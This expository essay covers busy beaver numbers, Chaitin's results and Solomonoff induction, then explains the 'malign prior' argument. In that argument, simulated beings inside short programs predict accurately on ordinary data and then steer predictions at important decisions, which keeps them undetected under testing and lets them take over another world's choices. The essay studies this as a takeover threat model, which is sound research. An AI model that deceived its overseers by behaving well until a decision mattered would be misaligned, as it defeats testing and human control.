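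*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that has found rules for eleven more six-state machines. The system, built at Google DeepMind, simulates a machine for five million steps and picks out patterns that recur on the tape. The language model Gemini then writes a short program to predict how the lengths of the blocks change. The system can also start the machine on any tape it chooses, which helps with rare cases. For Antihydra, a rule based only on the normal run would miss the halting case, because an empty first block and an odd b might not occur together in billions of steps. Starting the machine on a tape that has both reveals the halting case.

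The system then writes a formal proof of the rules in Lean, another proof assistant. The proof excludes formulas that fit only the first few million steps. Seven of the eleven results came from a second stage, in which a newer Gemini model worked with all the earlier results. The system also proved rules for fifteen machines that people had already studied.

For each of the eleven new machines, the proofs replace the question of whether it halts with an equivalent question about numbers. They do not answer that question, which may turn out to be easy or as hard as Antihydra's. Dos Santos and colleagues provisionally call the machines Cryptids, but under a looser definition that does not require the remaining problem to be hard.

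As of 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki listed 608 six-state machines that no one had proved to halt or run forever, counting equivalent machines as one. AI systems helped with many recent solutions. But even if someone settled the other 607, BB(6) would remain unknown until someone settled Antihydra, because it might halt after running longer than the current record. It would have no effect on the value if someone proved that it never halts.

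### Why no program can compute BB

Aaronson's survey gives a short argument that BB eventually outgrows every function a program can compute, so no program can compute BB. A hard problem that prevents us from finding BB(6) would not be enough to show this.

Let f be such a function, for example f(n) = 2↑↑n.

1. Some Turing machine computes f(n) when n is on its tape. Add a loop so that it then idles for more than f(n) steps before halting. Suppose that this machine has 1,000 states.
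2. For a particular n, add some states that write n on the blank tape first. This takes roughly one state for each binary digit of n.
3. The new machine starts on a blank tape and halts after more than f(n) steps. For n = 2,000, which has 11 binary digits, it has about 1,011 states. So BB(1,011) is greater than f(2,000).
4. A machine with more states can run at least as long, so BB(2,000) is also greater than f(2,000). The same holds for every larger n, because the number of digits grows much more slowly than n.

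A more complicated f might need a million states instead of a thousand, but BB would still overtake it, only later. If a program could compute BB, BB would have to outgrow itself, which is impossible, so no such program exists.

Since no program can compute BB, no program can solve the halting problem, which is Turing's result. If a program could decide whether any given machine halts, another program could compute BB(n) by listing all the n-state machines, discarding those that never halt, running the rest until they halt and taking the longest running time.

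Conversely, anyone who knew BB(n) could solve the halting problem for n-state machines by running each one for BB(n) steps. A machine that has not halted by then never will. Any larger number would also work, so no program can compute even an upper limit on BB(n) for every n.

Knowing busy beaver numbers would settle some famous questions in principle. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that searches for a counterexample and halts if it finds one. Someone who knew BB(25) could run the machine for that many steps, and if it hadn't halted by then, the conjecture would be true. In practice, the run would take too long for anyone to finish.

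### From running times to shortest programs

The Solomonoff prior measures program length in bits on the reference machine, so it calls for a slightly different version of the busy beaver number. Let B(n) be the longest running time of any halting program of at most n bits. The argument above works almost unchanged for B, because a program also needs only a few extra bits to include n.

B grows so fast that a few extra bits make an enormous difference. A slightly longer program can store the longest-running program of at most n bits as data, run it while counting the steps, and then idle for, say, 2 to the power of that count. Aaronson shows that in most programming languages this needs only about log n extra bits, plus a constant that depends on the function used to set the idling time. That function could also be a tower of exponents or any other computable function.

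Someone who knew B(n) could also find a shortest program for any string x of complexity at most n, and therefore the exact value of K(x). Suppose that someone knew B(20). They could run each of the roughly two million strings of at most 20 bits as a program for B(20) steps, ignore those still running, and look at what the rest had printed. If a 17-bit program printed x and nothing shorter did, then K(x) = 17. If none of them printed x, then K(x) is greater than 20.

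This also works in reverse, with a small loss. Suppose someone knows K(x) for every string x of m bits. They run all programs side by side until, for each x, a program of length K(x) has printed it. Let T be the longest time any of these shortest programs takes. Then T is a safe time limit for all programs slightly shorter than m bits.

To see why, suppose a short program p halts after more than T steps. A search like the one above could use p's running time as its limit and find the true complexity of every m-bit string. It could then print the first m-bit string with a complexity of at least m. Such a string must exist, because there are 2^m m-bit strings but fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits. The search needs only p, the number m and a fixed amount of other code. If p were much shorter than m bits, the search would itself be a program of fewer than m bits that prints a string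 no program that short can print. So p can be at most a few multiples of log m shorter than m bits.

Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, shows that the largest number with complexity at most n equals the longest running time of a program of at most n bits, up to a constant shift in n. A long-running program needs only a little more code to print its own running time, and a program that prints a huge number needs only a little more code to count up to it. The result holds for both ordinary programs and prefix-free ones, such as those of the reference machine. Andreev also shows that the prefix-free version grows more slowly, because such a program has to indicate where it ends, but that slightly more than log n extra bits make up the difference.

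### One number that contains the answers

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number, Omega, that encodes all this information. It is the probability that the reference machine halts when coin tosses determine its input tape. This probability equals the sum of 2^(−length) over all halting programs.

The first n binary digits of Omega are enough to determine which programs of at most n bits halt. Suppose Omega begins 0.101 in binary, so that it lies between 5/8 and 6/8. We can run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight to a running total when it halts. Eventually the total reaches 5/8. Any program of 3 bits or fewer that halted after that would add at least 1/8, bringing the total to at least 6/8, which is more than Omega. So no more programs of that length will halt, and the longest run among those that already have is B(3).

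With the first thousand digits of Omega, the same procedure would determine whether each program of up to a thousand bits halts, and there are more than 10^300 strings that short. B(n) in turn gives the first n digits of Omega, except for roughly the last log n. But these digits would be of little practical use, because waiting for the total to get close enough to its limit would take far longer than any time a person could write down with a formula.

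### Why proofs of complexity run out

There is also a direct argument that no program can compute K. Suppose that one could. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity greater than a million bits. Say that the program for K and the search take 5,000 bits together, and that writing down "a million" takes 30 more. Then a program of 5,030 bits prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. That is a contradiction. (If the program for K were itself longer than a million bits, a higher limit would produce the same contradiction.)

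Chaitin turned this into a theorem about proofs in the 1970s. We fix a set of axioms, such as those of set theory, and assume that they prove only true statements about programs. We then replace the program for K with one that searches through all proofs from those axioms until it finds a proof that some string x has K(x) > L, and prints x. If this program takes 5,030 bits and L is 6,000, finding such a proof would mean that a 5,030-bit program prints a string whose shortest program is longer than 6,000 bits. So the axioms cannot prove K(x) > 6,000 for any string x. The same holds for every larger L, because only the part of the program that writes down L gets longer, and it grows very slowly.

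Yet almost all long strings are complex. If someone tosses a coin a million times and writes down the results, the chance that the string has a complexity of at least 999,990 is more than 99.9%. A mathematician could be nearly certain that the string is this complex and still have no proof, from those axioms, that its complexity is even above 6,000.

Upper bounds on K(x) are easy to prove. To show that K(x) is at most 4,200, someone only has to run a 4,200-bit program and see that it prints x and halts. A person can therefore keep finding shorter programs and proving that each one works, but beyond a fixed length they can never prove that they have found the shortest one.

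### An uncomputable function and an unprovable value

BB is uncomputable because no single program gives the right answer for every n. Each individual value is still computable, because some program simply prints it. For BB(5), that program prints 47,176,870. Some program also prints BB(6), although nobody knows which one. Likewise, some program prints a table of the first thousand values, and for each string x, some program prints K(x).

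Whether we can prove a busy beaver value depends on which value it is and which axioms we use. The standard axioms for mathematics are those of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF. A statement is independent of ZF if nobody can prove or refute it from these axioms, assuming that they are sound. BB(n) is a definite number even when ZF is too weak to determine its value.

Because BB is uncomputable, ZF cannot prove the value of BB(n) for every n. If it could, a program could compute BB(n) by searching through all ZF proofs until it found one that ended in "BB(n) = k". The same goes for any other sound set of axioms that a program can list. New axioms may settle more values, but no program can keep supplying the right axioms, since that would also make BB computable.

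An explicit machine shows where the gap must have begun:

1. Build a machine that lists all proofs from the axioms of ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. Let n be its number of states.
2. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot contain a proof of its own consistency. So there is no proof in ZF that the machine runs forever.
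3. Suppose that there were a proof in ZF that BB(n) is some number k. Someone could then run the machine for k steps, see that it had not halted, and conclude that it never will. Written out in full, this would be the proof that step 2 rules out.

The value of BB(n) is therefore independent of ZF, and so is every later value, because each would give an even longer time limit for the same machine. Anyone who trusts ZF can be confident that this machine never halts. But nobody knows of a proof that Antihydra runs forever, from ZF or any other accepted axioms, and nobody has shown that no such proof exists.

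### From 7,910 states to 215

Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, gave the first explicit upper bound on how many states such a machine needs, 7,910. They wrote a special programming language and a series of compilers that prioritized a low number of states over everything else, which produced a machine with about 400,000 states. Most of the further reduction came from having the machine first write a compact program on its tape and then run it with a built-in interpreter, much like exec in Xu's python^10.

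Their machine did not search for contradictions in ZF directly. It tested a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman, who says that a stronger theory than ZF cannot settle it but has not published a proof. Stefan O'Rear soon replaced it with a direct search, which removed this weakness and also needed far fewer states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* records the later steps, of which these are the main ones:

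| States | Date | Discoverer | What the wiki links as support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | paper |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | source code and Aaronson's survey |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | bachelor's thesis |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | source code and announcement |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | source code |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | chat message |
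| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT | Rocq file |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT | Rocq file |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Rocq file |

The evidence for these results varies a good deal. A compiler error could produce a machine that doesn't search for contradictions, and nobody would notice from watching it run. Blanchard and colleagues described the 432-state result as "pending verification", and the wiki has no formal proof for it. There is even less evidence for the 335-state result.

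Mira, a Twitter user, had already claimed machines with 387, 314 and 256 states in September, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the first. A formal proof was still in progress at the end of that month, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly report on busy beaver research. The wiki's history table does not include any of these three claims.

The last three results in the table are easier to trust. Ketchersid formalised the 254-state result with Anthropic's Claude, Glazer's 230-state proof came from work with GPT and Claude, and Reshetnikov's 215-state proof also involved Claude. The language models' role in writing these proofs matters little because Rocq checks every step. People still have to check that each formal statement is about the intended machine and axioms, but that is much less work than checking the whole argument.

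Some of the savings come from leaving out axioms. Most of these machines search for contradictions in ZF without the axiom of regularity, which forbids a set from containing itself. BusyBeaverWiki's *Talk:Logical independence* (2025) explains that this smaller theory is consistent exactly when ZF is, so the machine stores fewer axioms and still halts in the same circumstances. Adding the axiom of choice, which many mathematicians also use, would not help settle any more values of BB.

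These machines are not very large in bits. A 215-state table written out plainly takes just under 4,200 bits, the same as the invented total for our own universe in the earlier comparison of world programs.

The first value independent of ZF therefore lies between BB(6) and BB(215), inclusive. BB(5) is excluded because its proof can be carried out in ZF. In 2020 Aaronson conjectured that BB(20) is independent of ZF. After the new bound on BB(6) in 2025, he wrote that he should perhaps lower his guess to 7, 8 or 9 states.

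## What does uncomputability stop us from ruling out?

No program can compute the busy beaver number BB(n) for every n. It follows that no general method can find the shortest program for every dataset, or work out what every short program does. This seems to leave open the possibility that the shortest program that predicts the data simulates a world with minds in it.

The steps before the conclusion are correct. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "might" means, and on which of these claims someone wants to rule it out with:

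- No program shorter than the best one found so far fits the data.
- A particular short program that has printed nothing yet will never print the data.
- No stage of a particular program's run contains a mind.

No general method settles any of these claims in every case, but people can prove each of them in some cases. The obstacles differ from claim to claim.

### Proving that no shorter program fits

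Suppose the shortest known program that outputs a million bits of typing is 4,200 bits long. By Chaitin's theorem, any sound set of axioms has a length limit, and the axioms cannot prove that any particular string needs a program longer than that. The theorem is about programs that halt after printing the string, but the same argument works for programs that keep printing.

Below the limit, such proofs exist. There are only 2,046 strings of at most 10 bits, so someone could check each one and show that it either prints something else or runs forever without printing the data. The BB(5) proof was the same kind of check on a much larger scale.

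Counting can also make us nearly certain, without a proof, that a string has no short program. There are fewer than 2^4200 programs shorter than 4,200 bits, and 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits. If the data came from coin tosses, the chance that any of those programs would print them is below 2^(−995,800). But the typing already has a 4,200-bit program, so it is nothing like a typical string, and we can't use counting to determine whether it also has a program of 4,100 bits.

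A commenter called gjm makes a related point on Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021). Even when it seems clear which of two theories has the shorter program, we could be very wrong, because we should compare the shortest possible program for each, and nobody can be sure of having found those.

### Proving that a silent program will stay silent

If a program prints a wrong bit, or prints all the data, anyone who runs it for long enough will find out. The difficult programs are those that stop printing partway through or never print anything.

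No method can determine, for every program, whether it will never print anything. For any program q, we can write a new program that runs q without printing anything, then prints the data if q halts. A method that could always tell whether the new program stays silent forever would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

It is often easier to determine whether an individual program halts. For example, a program that returns to an earlier configuration will repeat itself forever. Other programs take a great deal of work. Chris Xu's *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (2024) proves that one of the roughly 30 five-state machines still unresolved at the time never halts. Researchers considered this machine one of the two hardest that remained. Xu described its tape as a list of whole numbers and gave rules for how the list changes. The formal proof for this machine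 runs to almost 7,000 lines, according to Blanchard and colleagues.

Even without a proof, we may have a good estimate of how likely a machine is to halt. Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that the six-state machine Antihydra ever halts at about 1 in 10^224,394,394, treating whether its values are odd or even as random. But they also mention a six-state machine with an estimated 2 in 5 chance of halting, so an estimate is sometimes not much use. They warn that a bad model can predict that a machine is certain to halt when it provably runs forever.

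If a silent 4,100-bit program eventually printed the typing, it would have about 10^30 times the weight of the 4,200-bit one. A finite search can only give a qualified answer, such as gjm's example of the shortest programs that fit the data among those under a gigabyte that finish within 10^100 cycles. The search cannot determine how far the resulting prediction is from M's.

### Proving that a run contains no mind

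Computer scientists often cite Rice's theorem, from 1953, to show that questions about programs have no general answer. The theorem concerns the function a program computes, meaning the output it gives for each input. If some of these functions have a property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether its function has that property.

Rice's theorem does not directly apply to whether a program contains minds, because the theorem is about what a program computes and the presence of minds depends on how it does so. Suppose one program prints a hundred ones and stops, while another simulates a town for a thousand years, erases it, and then prints a hundred ones. They compute the same thing, but we can assume that only the second contains minds.

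The halting problem implies that no method can tell, for every program, whether its run contains a mind. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and, if it finds one, simulate a human brain for an hour. Its run would contain a mind exactly if the conjecture is false. Any program q can replace the search, giving a program that runs q and then simulates a mind if q halts. A method that could always tell whether a program's run contains a mind could therefore tell whether any given q halts, which is impossible.

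All these programs could also print a one after every step and keep printing ones after they finish. Their outputs would then be identical, and there would still be no general way to tell which programs contain minds.

The construction fails if q itself simulates a mind and never halts, because the combined program then contains a mind even though q doesn't halt. We can avoid this by replacing q with a search for a solution to an equation. For every program, there is an equation that has a solution in whole numbers if and only if the program halts. Aaronson lists such equations among the simple-looking problems that can encode any computation. The new program tries one set of numbers after another and simulates a mind if it finds a solution. This fix assumes that putting numbers into an equation does not itself create a mind, which few people would dispute.

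Some programs are easy to rule out as containing minds, such as a loop that only prints ones forever. Nobody knows whether Antihydra halts, but its rules let us describe its whole run as two blocks of ones that grow and shrink. If that process isn't a mind, Antihydra never contains one, whether or not it halts. So we can sometimes tell whether a program contains a mind without knowing whether it halts.

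### Fox on the traits of intelligent machines

Matthew Fox's *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) applies the same distinction to artificial intelligence. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues argued from the halting problem and Rice's theorem that no general method can determine whether a machine is intelligent or whether it will harm people. Fox thinks they applied Rice's theorem to traits it does not cover.

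Fox calls a trait semantic if it depends only on the function a machine computes, and syntactic otherwise. By a version of Rice's theorem, a semantic trait is undecidable if some machines have it and others don't. Syntactic traits may be decidable or undecidable. A program can check whether a machine has five states, but no program can tell for every machine whether it will ever write a particular symbol on its tape.

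One of Fox's examples resembles the simulated town. A machine writes a secret on its tape, erases it, and then does an ordinary calculation. Its output is harmless, but anyone watching the tape could have read the secret. Fox concludes that keeping information contained is a syntactic trait, and that it is still an open question whether this trait is decidable.

For intelligence, the argument needs several assumptions:

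- Turing machines can compute anything that a physical system can compute, a claim known as the physical Church–Turing thesis.
- Some Turing machines are intelligent, and others are not.
- An intelligent machine has to work within some time limit. Fox asks whether we would be as impressed by ChatGPT if each reply took a year.

The time limit makes intelligence a syntactic property, because any machine that meets the limit has slower equivalents that exceed it. Fox offers this only as a conjecture, and says that nobody can prove intelligence decidable or undecidable without a more formal definition.

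This does not reopen the question about minds in a program's run, because the time limit does not apply there. If a simulated person takes a billion years of machine time to finish a thought, the thought is no different for them, and M doesn't give a program less weight for running slowly. A test with a fixed deadline could run the program until then. Without a deadline, the mind might appear only after q halts, however long that takes, so the argument from the halting problem still holds. The argument doesn't rely on the physical Church–Turing thesis either, since M includes only programs, but it does assume that some program contains a mind and that there is a definite fact about which programs do.

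### What a known value of B would settle

If someone knew a large enough value of B, the longest running time of any halting program up to a given length in bits, how much of the problem would remain?

For the million bits of typing, each program p of at most 4,200 bits has a slightly longer counterpart that runs p and halts once p has printed a million bits. If the number "a million" takes 30 bits and the rest of the extra code takes 170 (invented figures), the counterpart has at most 4,400 bits. If it ever halts, it halts within B(4,400) steps. So if p has not printed a million bits by then, it never will.

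As in the earlier example with B(20), someone who knew B(4,400) could therefore run every string of up to 4,200 bits for that many steps. They would then have a complete list of the programs in this range that print the data, and would know which silent programs will stay silent. They would also have a finite record of each listed program's run up to the last bit of data. They could extend these records to the next bit in the same way, by changing the count from a million to a million and one.

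The only remaining step would be to look through the records for minds, and B doesn't help with that. A machine that counts upwards in binary will eventually write a number that encodes the complete state of somebody's brain. The next number is one larger and almost certainly doesn't describe what the brain would do next, so most people would say that there is no mind there. It is harder to say whether a program that reads successive states of a brain from a stored list, in the right order, without calculating one from another, is a mind or only a recording of one. Fox recalls the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument, which asks whether a program that converses fluently in Chinese understands any of it. People who disagree about such cases would still disagree after seeing the full record.

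If they could agree on a test for a mind and write it as a program that examines any stretch of a run, uncomputability would be the only obstacle left. They could write a program that runs p until the test finds a mind and then halts. Given a somewhat larger value of B, they would know how long to wait for it to halt, and so could settle whether the test ever finds a mind, even if p runs forever.

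### Running time is enough to defeat inspection

Nobody could carry out this procedure, and uncomputability is only part of the reason. There are about 10^1264 strings of up to 4,200 bits, far too many to run even for one step each. The running times are an even bigger obstacle. A laptop can simulate the five-state busy beaver's whole run, but the longest known halting run of a six-state machine is too long to simulate step by step.

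A more modest limit would hardly help. Suppose that someone proved that every program of at most 4,200 bits either prints the data within 10^200 steps or never does. Finding the shortest program would then be a finite task with a known end, and nobody would be able to finish it. As gjm observes, a search restricted to programs of limited length would be too expensive to do anything useful even if we turned the whole observable universe into a computer and ran it for as long as the universe has existed. (Another commenter, NunoSempere, objects that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences works rather like a small version of such a search, and people find it useful.)

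### From states to bytes

How small are the machines that cause these problems? A two-symbol machine with n states has 2n entries in its table. Each entry specifies one of two symbols to write, one of two directions to move, and one of n + 1 places to go next, which are the n states and the halt. That makes 4n + 4 choices per entry and (4n + 4)^(2n) machines. For five states this is 24^10, or about 6.3 × 10^13, so it takes about 46 bits to specify one. (The figure of 44 bits for five states comes from a count that treats all halting instructions as the same.)

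| States | Bits | Bytes | What is known or claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | 6 | BB(5) is proved |
| 6 | 58 | 7 | Antihydra and hundreds of others are open |
| 15 | 180 | 23 | Yudkowsky bets that one contains a civilisation |
| 215 | about 4,200 | about 525 | ZF cannot prove that one of them never halts, if ZF is consistent |

The last row gives a limit for one particular machine, so it does not mean that 525-byte programs are generally beyond analysis. But the machine does provide an explicit example of an unprovable claim about minds. Suppose it searches for a contradiction in ZF and simulates a mind if it finds one. Anyone who trusts ZF will be confident that the mind never appears, but ZF cannot prove it.

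At the other end of the table, the five-state census gives some idea of what programs a few bytes long can do. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no five-state machine that halts leaves more than 4,098 ones on the tape. Many of the machines that never halt fall into loops or count in various ways. Among the strangest are a double counter based on Fibonacci numbers and a disguised version of Gray code, a way of counting in which only one digit changes at a time. It seems reasonable to infer that none of these runs contains a mind, but proving that the machines never halt did not involve searching them for minds.

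The census left out machines with no halting instruction because they never halt, but a world program doesn't need to halt. It also covers only runs that start on a blank tape. A universal machine could run any program if its tape started with the right contents, and nobody knows whether any five-state machine is universal. Finally, 46 bits is below the range of 10 to 1,000 bytes that Mark Xu considers reasonable for the smallest inhabited world. Ten bytes would correspond to between seven and eight states, and researchers have no complete census of machines that large.

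These conversions are rough. A plain table wastes space, because renaming a machine's states doesn't change its behavior. Only 28 bits are needed to tell apart the machines in the census, and ignoring state names would shorten the 215-state table to about 2,840 bits. On the reference machine, the program would also need code to interpret the table. Converting a program into a Turing machine is awkward too. By a result in Aaronson's survey, it takes roughly a thousand states just to write a typical 10,000-bit string on the tape.

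### From "not excluded" to "likely"

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe. Life evolves there, and its descendants eventually form a civilisation so large that writing its size requires arrow notation. He then calls 400 bits an overestimate, and bets that a halting machine with something like 15 states contains such a civilisation. He writes that anyone who finds this unreasonable is "not acquainted with the Busy-Beaver problem".

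Busy beaver numbers remove one objection to the bet, that such a small machine would stop too soon, but they don't show that the machine simulates a mind. The record machines that people understand run for so long because of loops that do arithmetic. By 2016 an online contributor had shown that BB(18) exceeds Graham's number, which is far too large to write as a tower of exponents, and the proof didn't rely on a simulated mind.

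There are better reasons to take the bet seriously. There are about 10^54 machines with 15 states, and Yudkowsky needs only one. Our own universe seems to have short laws, and it has produced minds. But neither reason depends on busy beaver numbers being uncomputable. Even if he won, the machine would have little influence on a prediction unless it printed somebody's data with less code than competing programs.

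Uncomputability itself is no evidence that short programs contain minds. If only living brains can have minds, a view Fox mentions and rejects, then no program contains a mind, but BB is still uncomputable. Because BB is uncomputable either way, its uncomputability can't favour either view. The fact that nobody has ruled out minds in short programs is also weak evidence for them if nobody could have ruled them out whether or not they were there. Nobody has ruled out that Antihydra halts, but the researchers who study it are nearly certain that it doesn't.

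Still, someone who has to rely on a prediction may reasonably want more than a lack of evidence against it. An engineer who cannot inspect a bridge's cables can close the bridge without believing that the cables are broken. The case for caution is stronger with M than with most methods, because one undiscovered program can have 10^30 times the weight of all the known programs that have been tested against the evidence. But this is a reason to distrust any prediction that someone claims to have derived from M, not a special reason to worry about minds, since the undiscovered program could just as well be a piece of arithmetic that continues the data differently.

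Going from "not excluded" to "likely" requires an argument that programs containing minds would do better than the alternatives. Christiano tries to give one by reasoning from what the inhabitants of a simulated world would want and could do. Uncomputability enters his argument only because nobody can check how the program lengths compare.

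## Would minds inside a program have the motive and the means to bend its predictions?

Christiano published the malign prior argument in a 2016 essay, and Mark Xu added examples and replies to objections in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some very short programs simulate worlds in which intelligent beings with goals evolve.
2. Some of these beings discover that their world has a short program, and conclude that what they do affects M.
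3. They find a spot in their world that a short readout rule would read, and take control of it.
4. They use the spot to write out data that a predictor in another universe has already seen. Their program then fits that predictor's data and keeps its weight.
5. They do this only for predictors that use M to make important decisions. When such a decision comes up, they write whatever continuation suits them.

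For step 1, Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four states could run worlds hospitable to life. The census of five-state machines shows no sign of this for machines whose single tape starts blank, though machines with several tapes and a random input have more resources. Xu thinks evolution needs so little to start that it should happen in many worlds. He expects the resulting beings to spread, because controlling more of their surroundings helps them achieve almost any goal.

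The argument works even if only one civilisation tries to influence M, provided its program is short compared with the other programs that predict equally well.

### What would they gain?

Suppose engineers in some universe consult M about which program to write and run next. Beings who controlled the prediction could steer the engineers towards a program that serves the beings' goals, or even recreates the beings themselves. Xu describes this as breaking into the other universe.

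This appeals only to beings who care what happens in universes they will never see, and Wyeth suspects that caring so much about this is a philosophical mistake. Christiano tries to make the idea more natural with a story about our descendants, who discover that all of physics is equivalent to a Turing machine with 22 states. They see nothing profound in Turing machines, but they have simulated many other civilisations and know that perhaps one in a million uses Turing machines to measure simplicity. They therefore think they may be living in the imagination of someone reasoning about a universal prior. They decide to devote a tiny fraction of their resources to influencing that person, which amounts to a billion billion years of work.

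Running all these simulations would take a lot of computation. Running time doesn't affect a program's weight in M, but the beings would have to give up whatever else they could do with the same computers. Xu replies that the amount of computation is roughly fixed, while the results could help them influence many universes, and that some worlds may have computing power to spare. But if the outcome depends on fine details of another universe's history, they would need very precise simulations, which would take more computation.

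Christiano suggests that the beings could use fewer resources by making the attempt with a probability of only 1%. This cuts their expected use of resources a hundredfold, but it also cuts the weight of their steered programs a hundredfold, a penalty of just under 7 bits. The critic who argued with him about readout rules compared this to buying a $100 pair of shoes with a probability of 1%, which costs a dollar on average but gets you only a hundredth of a pair. Christiano replies that influence doesn't shrink in proportion to weight. If the steered programs would have outweighed the unsteered ones by 1,000 to 1, they would have determined 99.9% of the prediction. After a hundredfold cut, the steered programs still outweigh the others by 10 to 1 and determine 91%.

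Rival civilisations might want opposite things from the same decision, and if their efforts cancel out, none has a reason to try. Xu doubts that this would happen often, because each extra bit halves a world's weight, so a single world may dominate any given version of M. Civilisations with different values would also care about different decisions. And if 100 rivals of equal weight did want the same one, each could act with 1% probability and expect a hundredth of the gains. Christiano expects them to strike bargains early. Wyeth is less sure that they could, because a civilisation in a computable world may find it hard to work out what the others are doing.

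If beings in simple worlds use M to work out which world they are in, manipulation could mislead them too, and they would all be better off if nobody tampered with it. Those who reason alike might therefore refrain, each expecting the others to make the same choice. But this protects only predictors who think about manipulation and can refrain from it in return. Someone who applies M mechanically, without asking who might have written the output, poses no threat of manipulation, so the beings don't have this reason to spare them.

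### Where would they write?

In the Game of Life, the cells that were alive at the start take the least code to specify, and reading them directly takes less code than reading them with 0 and 1 swapped. Xu therefore thinks that inhabitants would try to control the area around those cells. The inhabitants could also write in many places at once. Because weight falls quickly as the code gets longer, a few small regions might give them most of the influence they could have.

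Many spots would be out of the minds' reach, just as most of our own universe is too far away for us to affect, even at the speed of light. Christiano replies, as he does about long readout rules, that the innocent program also has to locate an awkward spot.

Other spots may change too fast. If a rule reads a cell at every tick, the beings have no time to work out the next bit between reads. They could instead calculate all the bits in advance and then play them back at full speed. If no machine can change a cell that quickly, they would have to settle for the simplest spot they can control.

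Christiano's critic raised the more basic objection that for every readout rule that turns a mark into a 1, an equally short rule turns it into a 0. The beings can't tell which rule applies, so it's unclear how they could make a 1 more likely.

The beings can influence the prediction without knowing whether the rule reverses their bits, by writing the old data as well as the new bit. Suppose the data are 0101 and the beings want the next bit to be 1, so they write 01011. The reversed rule reads this as 10100, which conflicts with the data at the first bit, so that program is eliminated. The remaining programs all read the marks as the beings intended and predict 1. Not knowing the rule halves the beings' weight, but the innocent program's weight is also halved, because it needs a bit to specify which way to read its camera. The beings still have to guess a place that some short rule reads,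 and writing the old data doesn't help them do so.

The critic also thought the beings would have good reason to leave their world's output alone. If they exist only because someone is running programs that fit some data, the output must have fitted so far without any effort from them. Interfering could end the simulation and kill everyone in it. He guessed that 31 out of 32 civilisations that tried to influence their output would do so to survive.

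Christiano rejects the premise that a wrong bit kills anyone, because M is a mathematical sum and nobody runs all the programs in it. He also has in mind programs that have printed nothing yet, because their readout rules start output only after an event that never occurs naturally, such as a collision at enormous energy. The beings inside can cause that event when they are ready.

### Does a late betrayal need extra code?

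A program that prints 739,284 ones and then switches to zeros needs extra code for the count. By the same reasoning, a predictor that makes accurate predictions for a million bits and then false ones should be longer than one that stays accurate.

Xu answers that a steered program needs no such code, because the beings inside it decide for themselves to predict well and to deviate later. But the program still has to be one whose inhabitants make that decision. The critic guesses that only one in 32 would be, so picking out such a program would take about 5 bits more than picking out one whose inhabitants merely imitate the data.

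### The anthropic update

Nobody can predict well in every possible universe, so the beings must choose where to be accurate. They gain nothing by predicting data that no decision depends on, such as data from a dust cloud, so they can ignore those data and put more weight on the rest. Christiano calls this the anthropic update because it uses a fact about the observer's situation, namely that someone is feeding these data to a predictor that uses M, on a particular reference machine, to make a decision that matters.

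Here is an example with invented numbers. There are a trillion possible sources of data, and the innocent programs divide their weight equally among them. Only 1,000 of the sources feed important decisions. The steered programs have a millionth of the innocent programs' total weight, but they divide it among those 1,000 sources.

| | An ordinary source | An important source |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of innocent programs | 10^(−12) | 10^(−12) |
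| Weight of steered programs | 0 | 10^(−9) |
| Steered programs' share | 0% | 99.9% |

The steered programs start with a millionth of the weight of the unsteered ones but end up with a thousand times as much in the cases that matter. Anyone who tested M on ordinary data would find nothing wrong with it.

In general, let w be the total weight of the steered programs divided by that of the innocent ones, and let s be the share of the innocent programs' weight that falls on important sources. The steered programs then outweigh the innocent ones at an important source by a factor of w/s. In the example, w is 10^(−6) and s is 10^(−9).

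Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a reference machine that suits a given civilisation, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. This would put s between 10^(−9) and 10^(−12). Christiano considers it plausible that w exceeds a millionth or a billionth. If w equals one of those limits, the steered programs have between one and a million times the weight of the innocent ones. The critic estimates 96 bits for everything that has to go right, which would make w about 10^(−29) and give the steered programs almost no influence.

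However, Xu's figure for s doesn't account for Wyeth's point that, under M, observations could just as well come from the inside of a star. If only one place in 10^40 supplies the data for an important prediction, then even the critic's steered programs would outweigh the innocent ones by a hundred billion to one. The result depends on two numbers that nobody knows to within a factor of a billion.

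The beings don't need to know which important source they are imitating, because they can pick one at random, with probabilities that reflect how much each matters to them. If we score forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, none can do better on average across the important sources than one who knows the sources' true distribution. Christiano concludes that the weight of programs steered this way, relative to the rest, should on average hold steady or rise as data come in, at least until the beings start to lie.

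According to *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, agents inside a program can make the anthropic update, but Solomonoff induction can't make it on its own. A possible remedy is a "naturalized" form of induction, which takes account of the predictor's place in the world and makes the same update. This might not be enough, because alien civilisations could guess plausible data, build such predictors themselves and feed them the data. Any such predictor would then have to allow for the possibility that it is one of the aliens' copies.

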